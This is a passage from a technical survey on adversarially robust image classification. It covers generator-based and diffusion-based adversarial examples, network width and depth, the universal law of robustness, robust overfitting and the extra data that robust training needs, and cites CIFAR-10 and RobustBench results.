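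A trained AdvGAN made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds. The gradient-sign attack took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimised each perturbation separately took more than three hours. These times exclude training the generator, which would have to continue during adversarial training as the classifier changed.

AdvGAN also caused errors that PGD did not. Mądry and colleagues published a robust MNIST network as a public challenge. PGD lowered its accuracy to 93.66%, while AdvGAN lowered it to 88.93%.

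The CIFAR-10 tests are less informative because they don't show what a generator could do with access to the robust network. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence, so they trained the generator against an ordinary wide residual network and transferred the examples to a version that had undergone PGD training. AdvGAN transferred better than the older attacks, with a success rate of 20.75%, compared with 14.9% for the gradient-sign attack. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, PGD computed directly against a similar robust network's weights caused errors on half of the pictures.

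Xiao and colleagues suggested that training a classifier on AdvGAN's examples might improve adversarial training, but they didn't try it. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) had already outlined a plan to train several generators against a saved copy of the classifier, each aimed at a random subset of classes, and to repeat this as the classifier's training continues. The plan was practical because a generator for a large ImageNet classifier took hours to train, while the classifier itself took weeks. Later work on AdvGAN has still focused on attacks. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) runs the generator repeatedly, giving it both the original picture and the current adversarial version, so that it can build up the perturbation in small steps.

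In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Chen et al. (2019) trained a classifier alongside a convolutional network that learns to generate attacks, replacing the hand-designed search. They report that this method "significantly outperforms" earlier adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RobustBench has no entry for it, so its AutoAttack score is not available for comparison.

### When the generator only supplies more pictures

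Despite its name, Rob-GAN leaves the attack to PGD. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, started from the observation that an adversarially trained network does much better on attacked training pictures than on attacked test pictures. Training protects a small region around each training picture and leaves the space between them undefended. A GAN can supply new pictures in that space, and PGD then perturbs real and generated pictures alike:

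loss = L_real + λ · L_fake

Each term is the average worst-case loss from ordinary adversarial training, the first over real pictures and the second over generated ones. The weight λ controls how much the generated pictures count.

Liu and Hsieh first train the generator together with a discriminator that has two outputs, one for whether a picture is real and one for its class. At this stage they use PGD to attack only the real pictures. They then drop the real-or-fake task and fine-tune the class output with the loss above. The conference version, *Rob-GAN* (2019), compares the result with adversarial training on the same network design without the GAN. *Rob-GAN* scales pixel values from −1 to 1, so the budgets below are half the published numbers to match the usual scale.

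| PGD budget on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 81.45% | 81.10% |
| about 2.6/255 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| about 5.1/255 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| about 10.2/255 | 23.58% | 30.25% |

The generated pictures raised accuracy under attack by 6.7 points at the largest attack budget in the table and hardly changed clean accuracy. On 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, they raised both, and clean accuracy rose from 20.05% to 32.4%. Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD, assuming that other gradient-based attacks would give the same results. AutoAttack might lower the accuracies in both columns, possibly by different amounts. Even if the gain is real, it comes from additional training pictures, so it doesn't show that a generator makes better attacks than PGD.

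### Too few kinds of attack

A generator trained only to fool the classifier may settle on a few perturbations that work on most pictures. Suppose two faint patterns, A and B, can each change the classifier's label from "cat" to "dog". If the generator already fools the classifier by adding A to nearly every cat, its loss does little to push it towards B. The classifier learns to resist A, but B still works. The generator may later switch to B, and while the classifier trains on B it can lose some of its resistance to A.

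PGD with random starts suffers less from this problem because it runs a new search around each picture. A deterministic generator with fixed weights always gives the same picture the same perturbation, so it can have a high success rate while covering only a small part of what an attacker could do. Croce and Hein found that different attacks can leave a classifier with similar robust accuracy but succeed on different pictures, so resisting one attack doesn't ensure resistance to another of similar strength.

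One remedy is to reward variety directly. *NAG* (2017), a generator for attacks, takes random numbers as input and adds a diversity term to its loss:

L_div = − Σ d( h(x + δ), h(x + δ′) )

Here δ and δ′ are two perturbations from the same batch, h is the output of one of the classifier's internal layers, and d measures distance. Minimising L_div pushes the two outputs apart. Because L_div compares internal features, two perturbations with different pixels but the same effect on the classifier do little to lower it. NAG gives L_div the same weight as the term for fooling the classifier.

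Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, made the perturbations used in training more varied. Earlier generators had produced one fixed perturbation in a single pass. Theirs builds a perturbation recursively over several passes and takes random input, so the same picture can receive different perturbations. According to the settings published with the code, the CIFAR-10 generator used a perturbation limit of 8/255, a weight of 0.5 on the diversity term, and ten iterations, which lose much of the speed that made generators attractive.

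Jang and colleagues reported that the resulting classifier was more robust than earlier ones under various white-box and black-box attacks. According to RobustBench, its accuracy is 78.91% on clean images and 34.95% under AutoAttack. An ordinary classifier scores zero under AutoAttack, so some of the robustness is real. The 34.95% may be slightly too high, because Jang and colleagues chose when to stop training based on test performance.

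Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scores 44.04%, nine points more, but it is also much larger, so the gap doesn't show that PGD makes better training examples. Jang and colleagues used a ResNet-20, which in its standard form has about 0.27 million weights. The WideResNet-34-10 that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues has about 46 million, or 170 times as many, and wider networks do better under attack even when the training method stays the same. Comparing by number of layers is misleading too, because the 18-layer network that reached 43.21% with one-step training has about 11 million weights, far more than the 20-layer ResNet-20. A fair test would train the same ResNet-20 once with the generator and once with PGD, then run AutoAttack on both, but RobustBench lists no PGD-trained ResNet-20.

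LAS-AT, which learns how to attack but keeps the gradient search, scores higher. A second network chooses settings for each image, such as the number and size of the PGD steps. LAS-AT reaches 56.26% on a WideResNet-34-10. TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation reaches 56.17% on the same architecture without a learned attacker, so the benefit of learning the attack is still unclear.

Varied examples within one perturbation budget also don't cover other kinds of perturbation. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, point out that most defences target a single kind, such as ℓ∞ perturbations, and that training on several kinds at once greatly increases computation. They train a noise generator to improve robustness to several kinds together.

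### Pictures made from scratch

A generator can also produce an adversarial picture without altering an existing one. Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, first trained a GAN that draws pictures of a requested class. They then searched its random input z for a picture that the target classifier gets wrong. In the notation of *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), the set of such pictures is

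{ x in O : f(x) ≠ o(x) }

where O is the set of legitimate images, f(x) is the classifier's answer and o(x) is the correct one. The definition contains no original picture and no perturbation budget.

The correct label is harder to establish for a picture generated from scratch than for an altered photograph. A slightly altered photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat", but a generated picture starts with only the class requested from the generator, which may not have drawn it properly. If a requested "3" comes out looking like an 8, a classifier that outputs "8" is correct. The search makes such cases more likely because it selects pictures for which the classifier's output differs from the requested label. Song and colleagues therefore asked people to judge them and found that the pictures belonged to the intended classes.

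These pictures fooled classifiers protected by strong adversarial training and certified defences on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of faces). This doesn't contradict the certificates, which cover only small changes to a given picture. However, the risk of wrong labels is a serious obstacle to using the pictures in training, because they would teach the classifier wrong answers. People can check a sample, but they can't realistically check every new batch in a long training run.

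*LADDER* (2022) stays closer to existing pictures. It extracts a picture's internal features from the classifier, moves them in relation to the decision boundary, and uses a generator to turn the altered features back into a picture. The classifier then trains on these pictures near the boundary. In a visual comparison on MNIST, the generated pictures looked more varied than PGD examples and generally more so than those of Song and colleagues. *LADDER* credits this variety with making the defence more effective, but looking varied is weak evidence that the pictures cover the attacks a classifier will face. RobustBench has no LADDER entry for CIFAR-10.

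*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator at test time and does not change how the classifier is trained. The generator comes from a GAN trained on unperturbed pictures. For each incoming picture x, the defence finds the random input z that minimises ‖x − G(z)‖², then classifies G(z) instead of x. Since the GAN has learned only clean pictures, its closest output should lack the attacker's changes. Samangouei and colleagues called the method consistently effective against different attacks, but *Robustness-via-Synthesis* notes that they had demonstrated this only for the one-step gradient-sign attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attacker can also search the GAN's own outputs for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and these contain no added changes for the defence to remove. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) uses such a search, and *Algorithms for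 Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says it broke Defense-GAN.

### Diffusion models

Recent generators of adversarial images mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. An ordinary guidance term can steer each step towards a requested class, such as "cat". An adversarial version also steers towards images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the finished image still looks like a cat but the classifier mislabels it.

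*NatADiff* (2025) found that strengthening this guidance makes the attack succeed more often but makes the pictures less varied. Using stronger guidance to get harder training examples would therefore limit their variety, a problem that also affects GAN-style generators. The best strength also differed between classifiers, and the researchers tuned it by hand for each one. In adversarial training the classifier changes constantly, so the tuning would have to be automatic.

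These methods make powerful attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes one by Chen and colleagues that alters the predicted clean picture at every step while preserving its most important regions. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time against leading RobustBench classifiers. This result shows that high ℓ∞ robustness gives little protection against such attacks. It doesn't invalidate the leaderboard's scores, because these attacks aim for natural-looking pictures and needn't keep each pixel change within 8/255.

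NatADiff and the methods in the survey are attacks, and their success rates don't measure how robust a classifier would become if trained on their images. Generating the images during training would also be slow, since a diffusion model runs its network at every denoising step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers and tests them mainly with AutoAttack, but it doesn't use the diffusion model to make adversarial images. Instead, it supports adversarial training with the model's synthetic images and uses the model's internal features as an extra learning signal. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries that mention synthetic images also describe them as additional training data, and none mentions training on adversarial images made by a diffusion model.

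## Wider and deeper networks

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Researchers usually measure it by the number of weights, or parameters, which grows when they add layers or widen existing ones. Under a fixed recipe for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, increasing the network's size from about 11 million to 267 million parameters has added seven to eight percentage points of robust accuracy. The gains shrink towards the top of that range, and the loss settings and the arrangement of layers also affect how much a larger network helps.

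### Why resisting attacks takes more capacity

A robust classifier has to put each training picture, and every permitted variation of it, on the correct side of a boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues argued that this requires a much more complicated boundary than separating the training pictures alone.

Images with only two pixels show why, since each can be plotted as a point. Suppose two cats lie at (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6), and two dogs at (0.35, 0.25) and (0.8, 0.7). A straight line separates them, because the second pixel is brighter than the first in both cats and darker in both dogs. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attacker can move each point anywhere within a square with sides of 0.2, so the first cat can cross the line to (0.2, 0.1). The four squares don't overlap, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. But it can't be linear, because the boundary has to bend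 twice to pass between the cats' squares and the dogs' squares.

If a network has too little capacity, adversarial training can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Even the small networks became accurate with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they predicted the same digit for every image. Attacks can't change such a prediction, but it is correct only about a tenth of the time.

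For CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a copy whose layers were ten times as wide. The last column gives the average loss on the examples used in training, so it refers to clean pictures in the first two rows and to attacked ones in the rest:

| Training | Width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Base | 92.7% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary | 10× | 95.2% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
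| One-step examples | Base | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| One-step examples | 10× | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD examples | Base | 79.4% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD examples | 10× | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Without adversarial training, widening the network did very little. It raised accuracy under a single gradient-sign step from 27.5% to 32.7%, but accuracy under PGD only to 3.5%. Even the PGD figure may overstate the benefit, since an equally wide, normally trained network on RobustBench scores 0.0% under AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) offers an explanation, reporting that larger networks had smaller gradients, which hindered gradient-based attacks, but remained vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises each perturbation separately.

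*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested networks from half to twice the normal size. Networks of intermediate size were the most robust without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, robustness to one-step attacks kept increasing with size, and robustness to iterated attacks mostly did too.

With PGD training, Mądry and colleagues' wide network scored 7.9 points higher than their narrow one on clean pictures, but only 2.1 points higher under attack. The training loss differed far more, at 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class. The wide network fitted the attacked training pictures almost perfectly but still failed on more than half of the attacked test pictures. Lack of capacity therefore explains the narrow network's poor fit to the training pictures,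 but it can't be the main reason the wide network fails on new ones.

### The universal law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a general version of the capacity argument. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5.

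Fitting n labels normally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke showed that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input. For a function f with p parameters that fits noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow,

Lip(f) ≥ C · √(nd/p)

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant. C collects constants, logarithmic factors and a term for how far the training error lies below the noise level.

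The proof starts with one smooth function, fixed before the data is drawn, and random labels of +1 or −1. When the number of input dimensions d is large, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. The function therefore can't be close to +1 at many random inputs and close to −1 at many others. If its Lipschitz constant is L, its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

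The chance that any of N candidate functions fits is at most N times the chance that a single one does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. The chance of a fit therefore stays negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Up to constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 5 for a network with 6 million parameters. It falls to about 2 for a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters and to about 0.8 for a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million.

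A network with 267 million parameters is not guaranteed to be robust, because the law gives only a minimum steepness for any function that fits the data, and training may find a much steeper one. A smooth fit can also be useless on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that needs only n(d + 1) parameters and consists of one smooth bump around each training picture, whose height equals the picture's label. It fits every training label but outputs zero for any picture far from all the training pictures. The law concerns training error, while robust accuracy depends on test pictures, and Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two an open problem.

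The theorem's assumptions also differ from the conditions of the CIFAR-10 tests:

- It uses ordinary straight-line distance, known as ℓ2, while the tests use ℓ∞. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version for ℓ∞ holds.
- It treats labels as numbers to predict with a small squared error. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension to common classification losses.
- The labels must contain noise, and the network must fit some of it. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the clean error of a good classifier as the noise level. Stopping training when the error reaches that level would avoid the law's conclusion.
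- The pictures must come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this condition and obtains a weaker bound of √(n/p), which suggests that a number of parameters proportional to n might be enough.

The right value of d is uncertain too. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so their effective dimension may be far below 3,072. If the effective dimension were 100 for CIFAR-10, nd would be 5 million, and even an 18-layer network with 11 million parameters would exceed that number.

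Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results, while calling the exercise "highly speculative". In those results, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law implies that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed, which overlaps with only the upper part of the observed range. For ImageNet, they estimated that at least 10 to 100 billion parameters would be needed, while the networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With the 14 million pictures they assumed, that would give only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. The law gives a reason why robust networks may need to be large, but it can't yet be used to predict the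 size they need.

### What a larger network adds under one recipe

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks to separate the effects of size, data, loss and other choices. In one experiment, they used plain adversarial training on twelve WideResNets, covering every combination of four depths and three widths. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% for the smallest network (28-10) to 53.24% for the largest (46-20). With 500,000 extra training photographs, it rose from 58.41% to 61.14%. Results for the smallest network varied by about a quarter of a point over ten repeats, so the overall gain is far too large to be chance, but many of the differences between neighbouring sizes are not.

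Clean accuracy rose as well, from 84.85% to 87.22% without the extra photographs, whereas increasing β in TRADES raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Adding depth was a slightly better use of compute than adding width. A WideResNet-46-15 and a WideResNet-28-20 each took about five hours to train, and the deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher, or 0.66 points higher with the extra photographs.

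Gowal and colleagues then combined their best choices: the TRADES loss, a smoother activation function, and a running average of the weights, which they used for testing in place of the final weights. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) provides a longer series of sizes, all trained with one million synthetic images. The robust accuracies are the best-known values on RobustBench:

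| Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| None | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| Photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Synthetic | PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| Synthetic | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| Synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
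| Synthetic | WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

Extra photographs made size only slightly more useful over the range tested in the experiment with twelve networks. The sizes matched in that experiment, and the gain from a larger network was 2.7 points with extra photographs and 2.4 without. The difference is much larger in the other two comparisons (3.1 points with extra photographs and 0.3 without), but these start from different networks. The number of parameters grew by a factor of 7.4 with extra photographs, from 36 to 267 million, and by a factor of only 1.4 without them, from 186 to 267 million.

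RobustBench lists two other recipes that use no extra images. In each, doubling the width of a WideResNet-34-10 roughly quadrupled its parameters and added just under 0.8 points.

In the series with synthetic images, the first two increases in size added 4.1 and 3.5 points. The last increase made the network about 50% deeper but added only 0.4 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. A separate RobustBench series, trained with 100 million synthetic images, rose from 58.50% to 63.38% and then 66.10% over the same first three sizes. Both series gained about 7.5 points between the 18-layer network and the WideResNet-70-16.

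Other changes to training can raise the score as much as a larger network does. With extra photographs, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 58.41% under Gowal and colleagues' plain recipe and 62.76% under their combined one. This 4.3-point gain exceeds the 3.1 points gained by moving to the WideResNet-70-16, although the combined recipe also gave more weight to the extra photographs. The larger network also took longer to train. On the same hardware and without extra photographs, it reached its peak accuracy after four hours, compared with an hour and a quarter for the WideResNet-28-10.

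### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) questioned whether width itself makes predictions harder to change. They defined perturbation stability as the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every permitted change, whether or not the prediction is correct. Robust accuracy counts only the images whose prediction is both stable and correct.

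They trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, in which the weight β penalises predictions that change under attack. Each result is the average of three runs under 20-step PGD:

| β | Width | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
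| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

Stability falls as width grows at either value of β. From width 1 to width 5, the gain in clean accuracy far outweighs the loss of stability, so robust accuracy rises. From width 5 to width 10 at β = 6, clean accuracy has little room to improve, and robust accuracy falls by 0.3 points. A larger β restores stability. The best β was 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. For the widest network, increasing β from 6 to 18 raised robust accuracy by 2.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7.

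This result matters because researchers often tune β on a small network, which takes less compute, and then reuse it on a large one. The original TRADES value of 6 was too low for the WideResNet-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues used for their main result.

However, the slight fall in robustness between widths 5 and 10 at β = 6 depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, FAB and Square Attack, and the wider network was 0.6 to 0.9 points more robust under all three. On CIFAR-100, the wider network also did slightly worse under PGD but better under the other three attacks. Their experiments show that keeping β fixed loses some of the benefit of width, but they give little evidence that extra width lowers robust accuracy overall.

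Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability through the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss function within the perturbation budget around an image. For fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they proved an upper bound on this constant proportional to √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. Making a network ten times as wide raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2. The constant itself may not rise with the bound, so they also estimated the slope while training WideResNets and found that it was generally steeper in the wider ones.

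Wu and colleagues' result can be reconciled with Bubeck and Sellke's law, in which more parameters permit a smoother fit. The law describes the smoothest function that a network of a given size might represent, while Wu and colleagues studied the functions that training produces. A wide network may be able to represent a smoother function that training finds only if the loss penalises instability strongly enough.

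Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, proved that widening a network reduces its robustness when it has too few parameters for its data and improves it when it has more than enough. The effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialised and how far training moves them. When the weights barely move, depth helps with LeCun initialisation and hurts with He initialisation, two common methods of choosing random starting weights. These results concern average robustness, so they don't directly predict accuracy under an attack that searches for the worst case.

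Tuning β for a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues automated it with a method called Width Adjusted Regularization. They tune β on a thin network and, at the end of training, record the ratio of the loss on clean images to the penalty for instability. While the wide network trains, the method raises β when the ratio is below the recorded value and lowers it when the ratio is above. On a WideResNet-34-10, β settled at 16.4 and the network reached 56.46% accuracy under PGD in 50 GPU-hours, including the tuning of the thin network. Trying six values of β by hand took 192 GPU-hours and reached 56.43%.

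Most of the improvement remained under AutoAttack. The WideResNet-34-10 reached 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network. Doubling the width of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the same method and extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 60.02% to 61.84%, so width still helped once β was adjusted for it.

### Where the extra layers go

The comparisons so far mostly enlarged whole networks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, changed individual parts. A WideResNet-34-10 has three stages, each with five blocks of two layers. Huang and colleagues varied the number of blocks in each stage between one, three, five, seven and nine, and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 using the plain adversarial objective.

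Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million differed in robustness by up to about six points. The most robust network had 22 million parameters, about half as many as the standard arrangement, which ranked 45th. It had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. All of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

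Shrinking the last stage saves so many parameters because its layers have the most filters. The standard stages have 160, 320 and 640 filters per layer, and the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the number of filters. A layer in the last stage therefore has about sixteen times as many weights as one in the first. Reducing only the last stage's width from 10 to 4 gave similar robustness, about 54%, with 17 million parameters. Making either of the first two stages shallower reduced robustness.

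Huang and colleagues conjecture that the early layers need capacity to learn the adversarial examples, while extra capacity in the last stage mainly makes the output more sensitive to changes in the input. They support this with a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which grows with width and much faster with depth. The bound assumes random weights, so it is weak evidence about trained networks.

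The experiments are better evidence, although they rely on 20-step PGD, which can overstate robustness. In an extreme case reported by Gowal and colleagues, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with the MART loss scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under stronger attacks. Choosing the best of 125 networks by test score also inflates the winner's score. But a small last stage again did better when Huang and colleagues varied one stage at a time. *RobArch* (2023) reports the same pattern for a different design, a four-stage ResNet-50 whose best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks.

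*Robust Principles* (2023) combines three rules for designing robust convolutional networks and tests them on networks with 26 to 267 million parameters. The rules raised AutoAttack accuracy by one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under several kinds of adversarial training. For a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 65.02% to 66.33%.

The redesigned network reaches 71.07% on RobustBench with 50 million synthetic images. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 from a different paper reaches 70.69% with the same number of synthetic images. The redesign appears to add only about 0.4 points in this comparison, although other differences in training may have affected the result.

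## More real images and data augmentation

Mądry and colleagues' wide network did far better on attacked training pictures than on attacked test pictures. A wider network can't do much to close this gap, but more varied training pictures might. Researchers have collected extra photographs from the web, trained on another dataset first, and altered the existing pictures at random. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra photographs raised robust accuracy more than six points above the TRADES result. Random alterations barely helped at first, but later gains reached about three points.

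### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because test accuracy rarely suffers even after the network fits every training picture. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, tracking accuracy under ten-step PGD and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training pictures was still decreasing.

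This decline is robust overfitting. It is slower and milder than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, and it affects PGD training and TRADES too. Rice and colleagues' results for ℓ∞ attacks show it on four datasets:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
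| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet average is the least certain, because accuracy varied by about nine points across those epochs.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Much of the progress that researchers had credited to new training methods came from this choice. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped early, reached 57.7% under the 20-step PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly more than the 56.6% reported for TRADES.

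Choosing the best epoch by its test score is a form of cheating, but here it made little difference. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training an 18-layer network. The network scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the epoch with the best test score.

They also tried lowering the learning rate more gradually, which made the curves smoother, but robust accuracy still declined and its peak was lower. Wider networks also overfitted, but their robust accuracy was higher both at the peak and at the end, so the decline doesn't mean that the network is too large.

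RobustBench lists Rice and colleagues' WideResNet-34-20 at 53.42% robust accuracy and 85.34% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is nine points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which had the same training objective. The newer network is twice as wide, but doubling the width added less than a point in two other recipes on the leaderboard, so early stopping probably accounts for most of the difference.

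### How many examples robustness needs

Early stopping limits the damage without removing its cause. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proposed that a dataset large enough for good clean accuracy may simply be too small for robust accuracy. They proved this for an artificial problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each "picture" is a list of d numbers:

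x = y · θ + σ · g

Here θ is the average picture of class +1, and −θ is the average of class −1. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1. Each entry of the noise g is an independent normal random number, and σ sets the noise's strength. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps the problem about equally hard as d increases.

A simple learner multiplies each of its n training examples by its label and averages the results to get a list of weights w. It then classifies a new picture x by the sign of w · x. The part of that score that comes from θ is about d. With a single training example, the noise in the score is about σ² · √d, and since σ² is proportional to √d, the noise is also proportional to d. If the constant in σ is small enough, the noise rarely changes the sign of the score, so one example gives 99% clean accuracy however large d is.

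An attacker with budget ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After n examples, each weight equals the true entry of θ plus noise of size σ/√n, and the sum is at most about d · √(1 + σ²/n). The signal of size d survives the attack if

ε · √(1 + σ²/n) < 1

For small ε, this requires n to be larger than about ε² · σ², which is proportional to ε² · √d. The noise in the weights mostly cancels on clean pictures, but the attacker can exploit every noisy weight at once, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example.

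With d = 3,072, σ² = 20, ε = 0.5 and every entry of θ equal to +1 or −1, one training example gives more than 99% clean accuracy but only about 1% robust accuracy. Ten examples give about 98% robust accuracy.

A better learner can't avoid the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if n is below a constant times ε² · √d / log d, every learner has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as guessing. In the proof, θ is random, and the n examples allow only a rough estimate of it. When n is small, every entry of the best estimate is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract the estimate from pictures of class +1 and add it to pictures of class −1, which makes the two classes indistinguishable to any learner that has only those n examples.

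If photographs followed this model, going from CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, to 224-by-224 images, which have 150,528, would multiply the required number of examples by seven. But the model makes the strong assumption that noise is independent in every entry and grows with d, and the lower bound applies only to a learner with no prior information about θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real photographs may contain less noise of this kind, and that the design of convolutional networks already includes some prior information about images.

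They also give a counterexample in which every entry is exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can then round its input, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example suffices for robust accuracy too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding-like layer greatly reduced the number of training images an MNIST network needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

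Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three real image datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the training set grew.

### Photographs without labels

Collecting photographs is easy, but labelling them takes human work. Two groups realised in 2019 that robust training may not need the labels. The TRADES penalty, for example, doesn't use them. An ordinary classifier can also label new pictures quite accurately, even though it isn't robust, and researchers call these labels pseudo-labels.

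Both groups proved that this works in Schmidt and colleagues' artificial problem, where the number of extra examples needed grows at the same rate with or without labels. Mistakes in the pseudo-labels do limited harm. If 10% are wrong at random, the signal in the average shrinks to 80% of its size but keeps its direction, and the noise still averages out.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They took their pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the other pictures show none of its ten classes. They selected and used the pictures as follows:

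1. They removed every near-duplicate of a CIFAR-10 test picture, which left about 65.8 million candidates.
2. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 to recognise eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and "none of these". For the eleventh class, they used a million random pictures found with unrelated search words.
3. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 50,000 candidates with the highest confidence, 500,000 in total.
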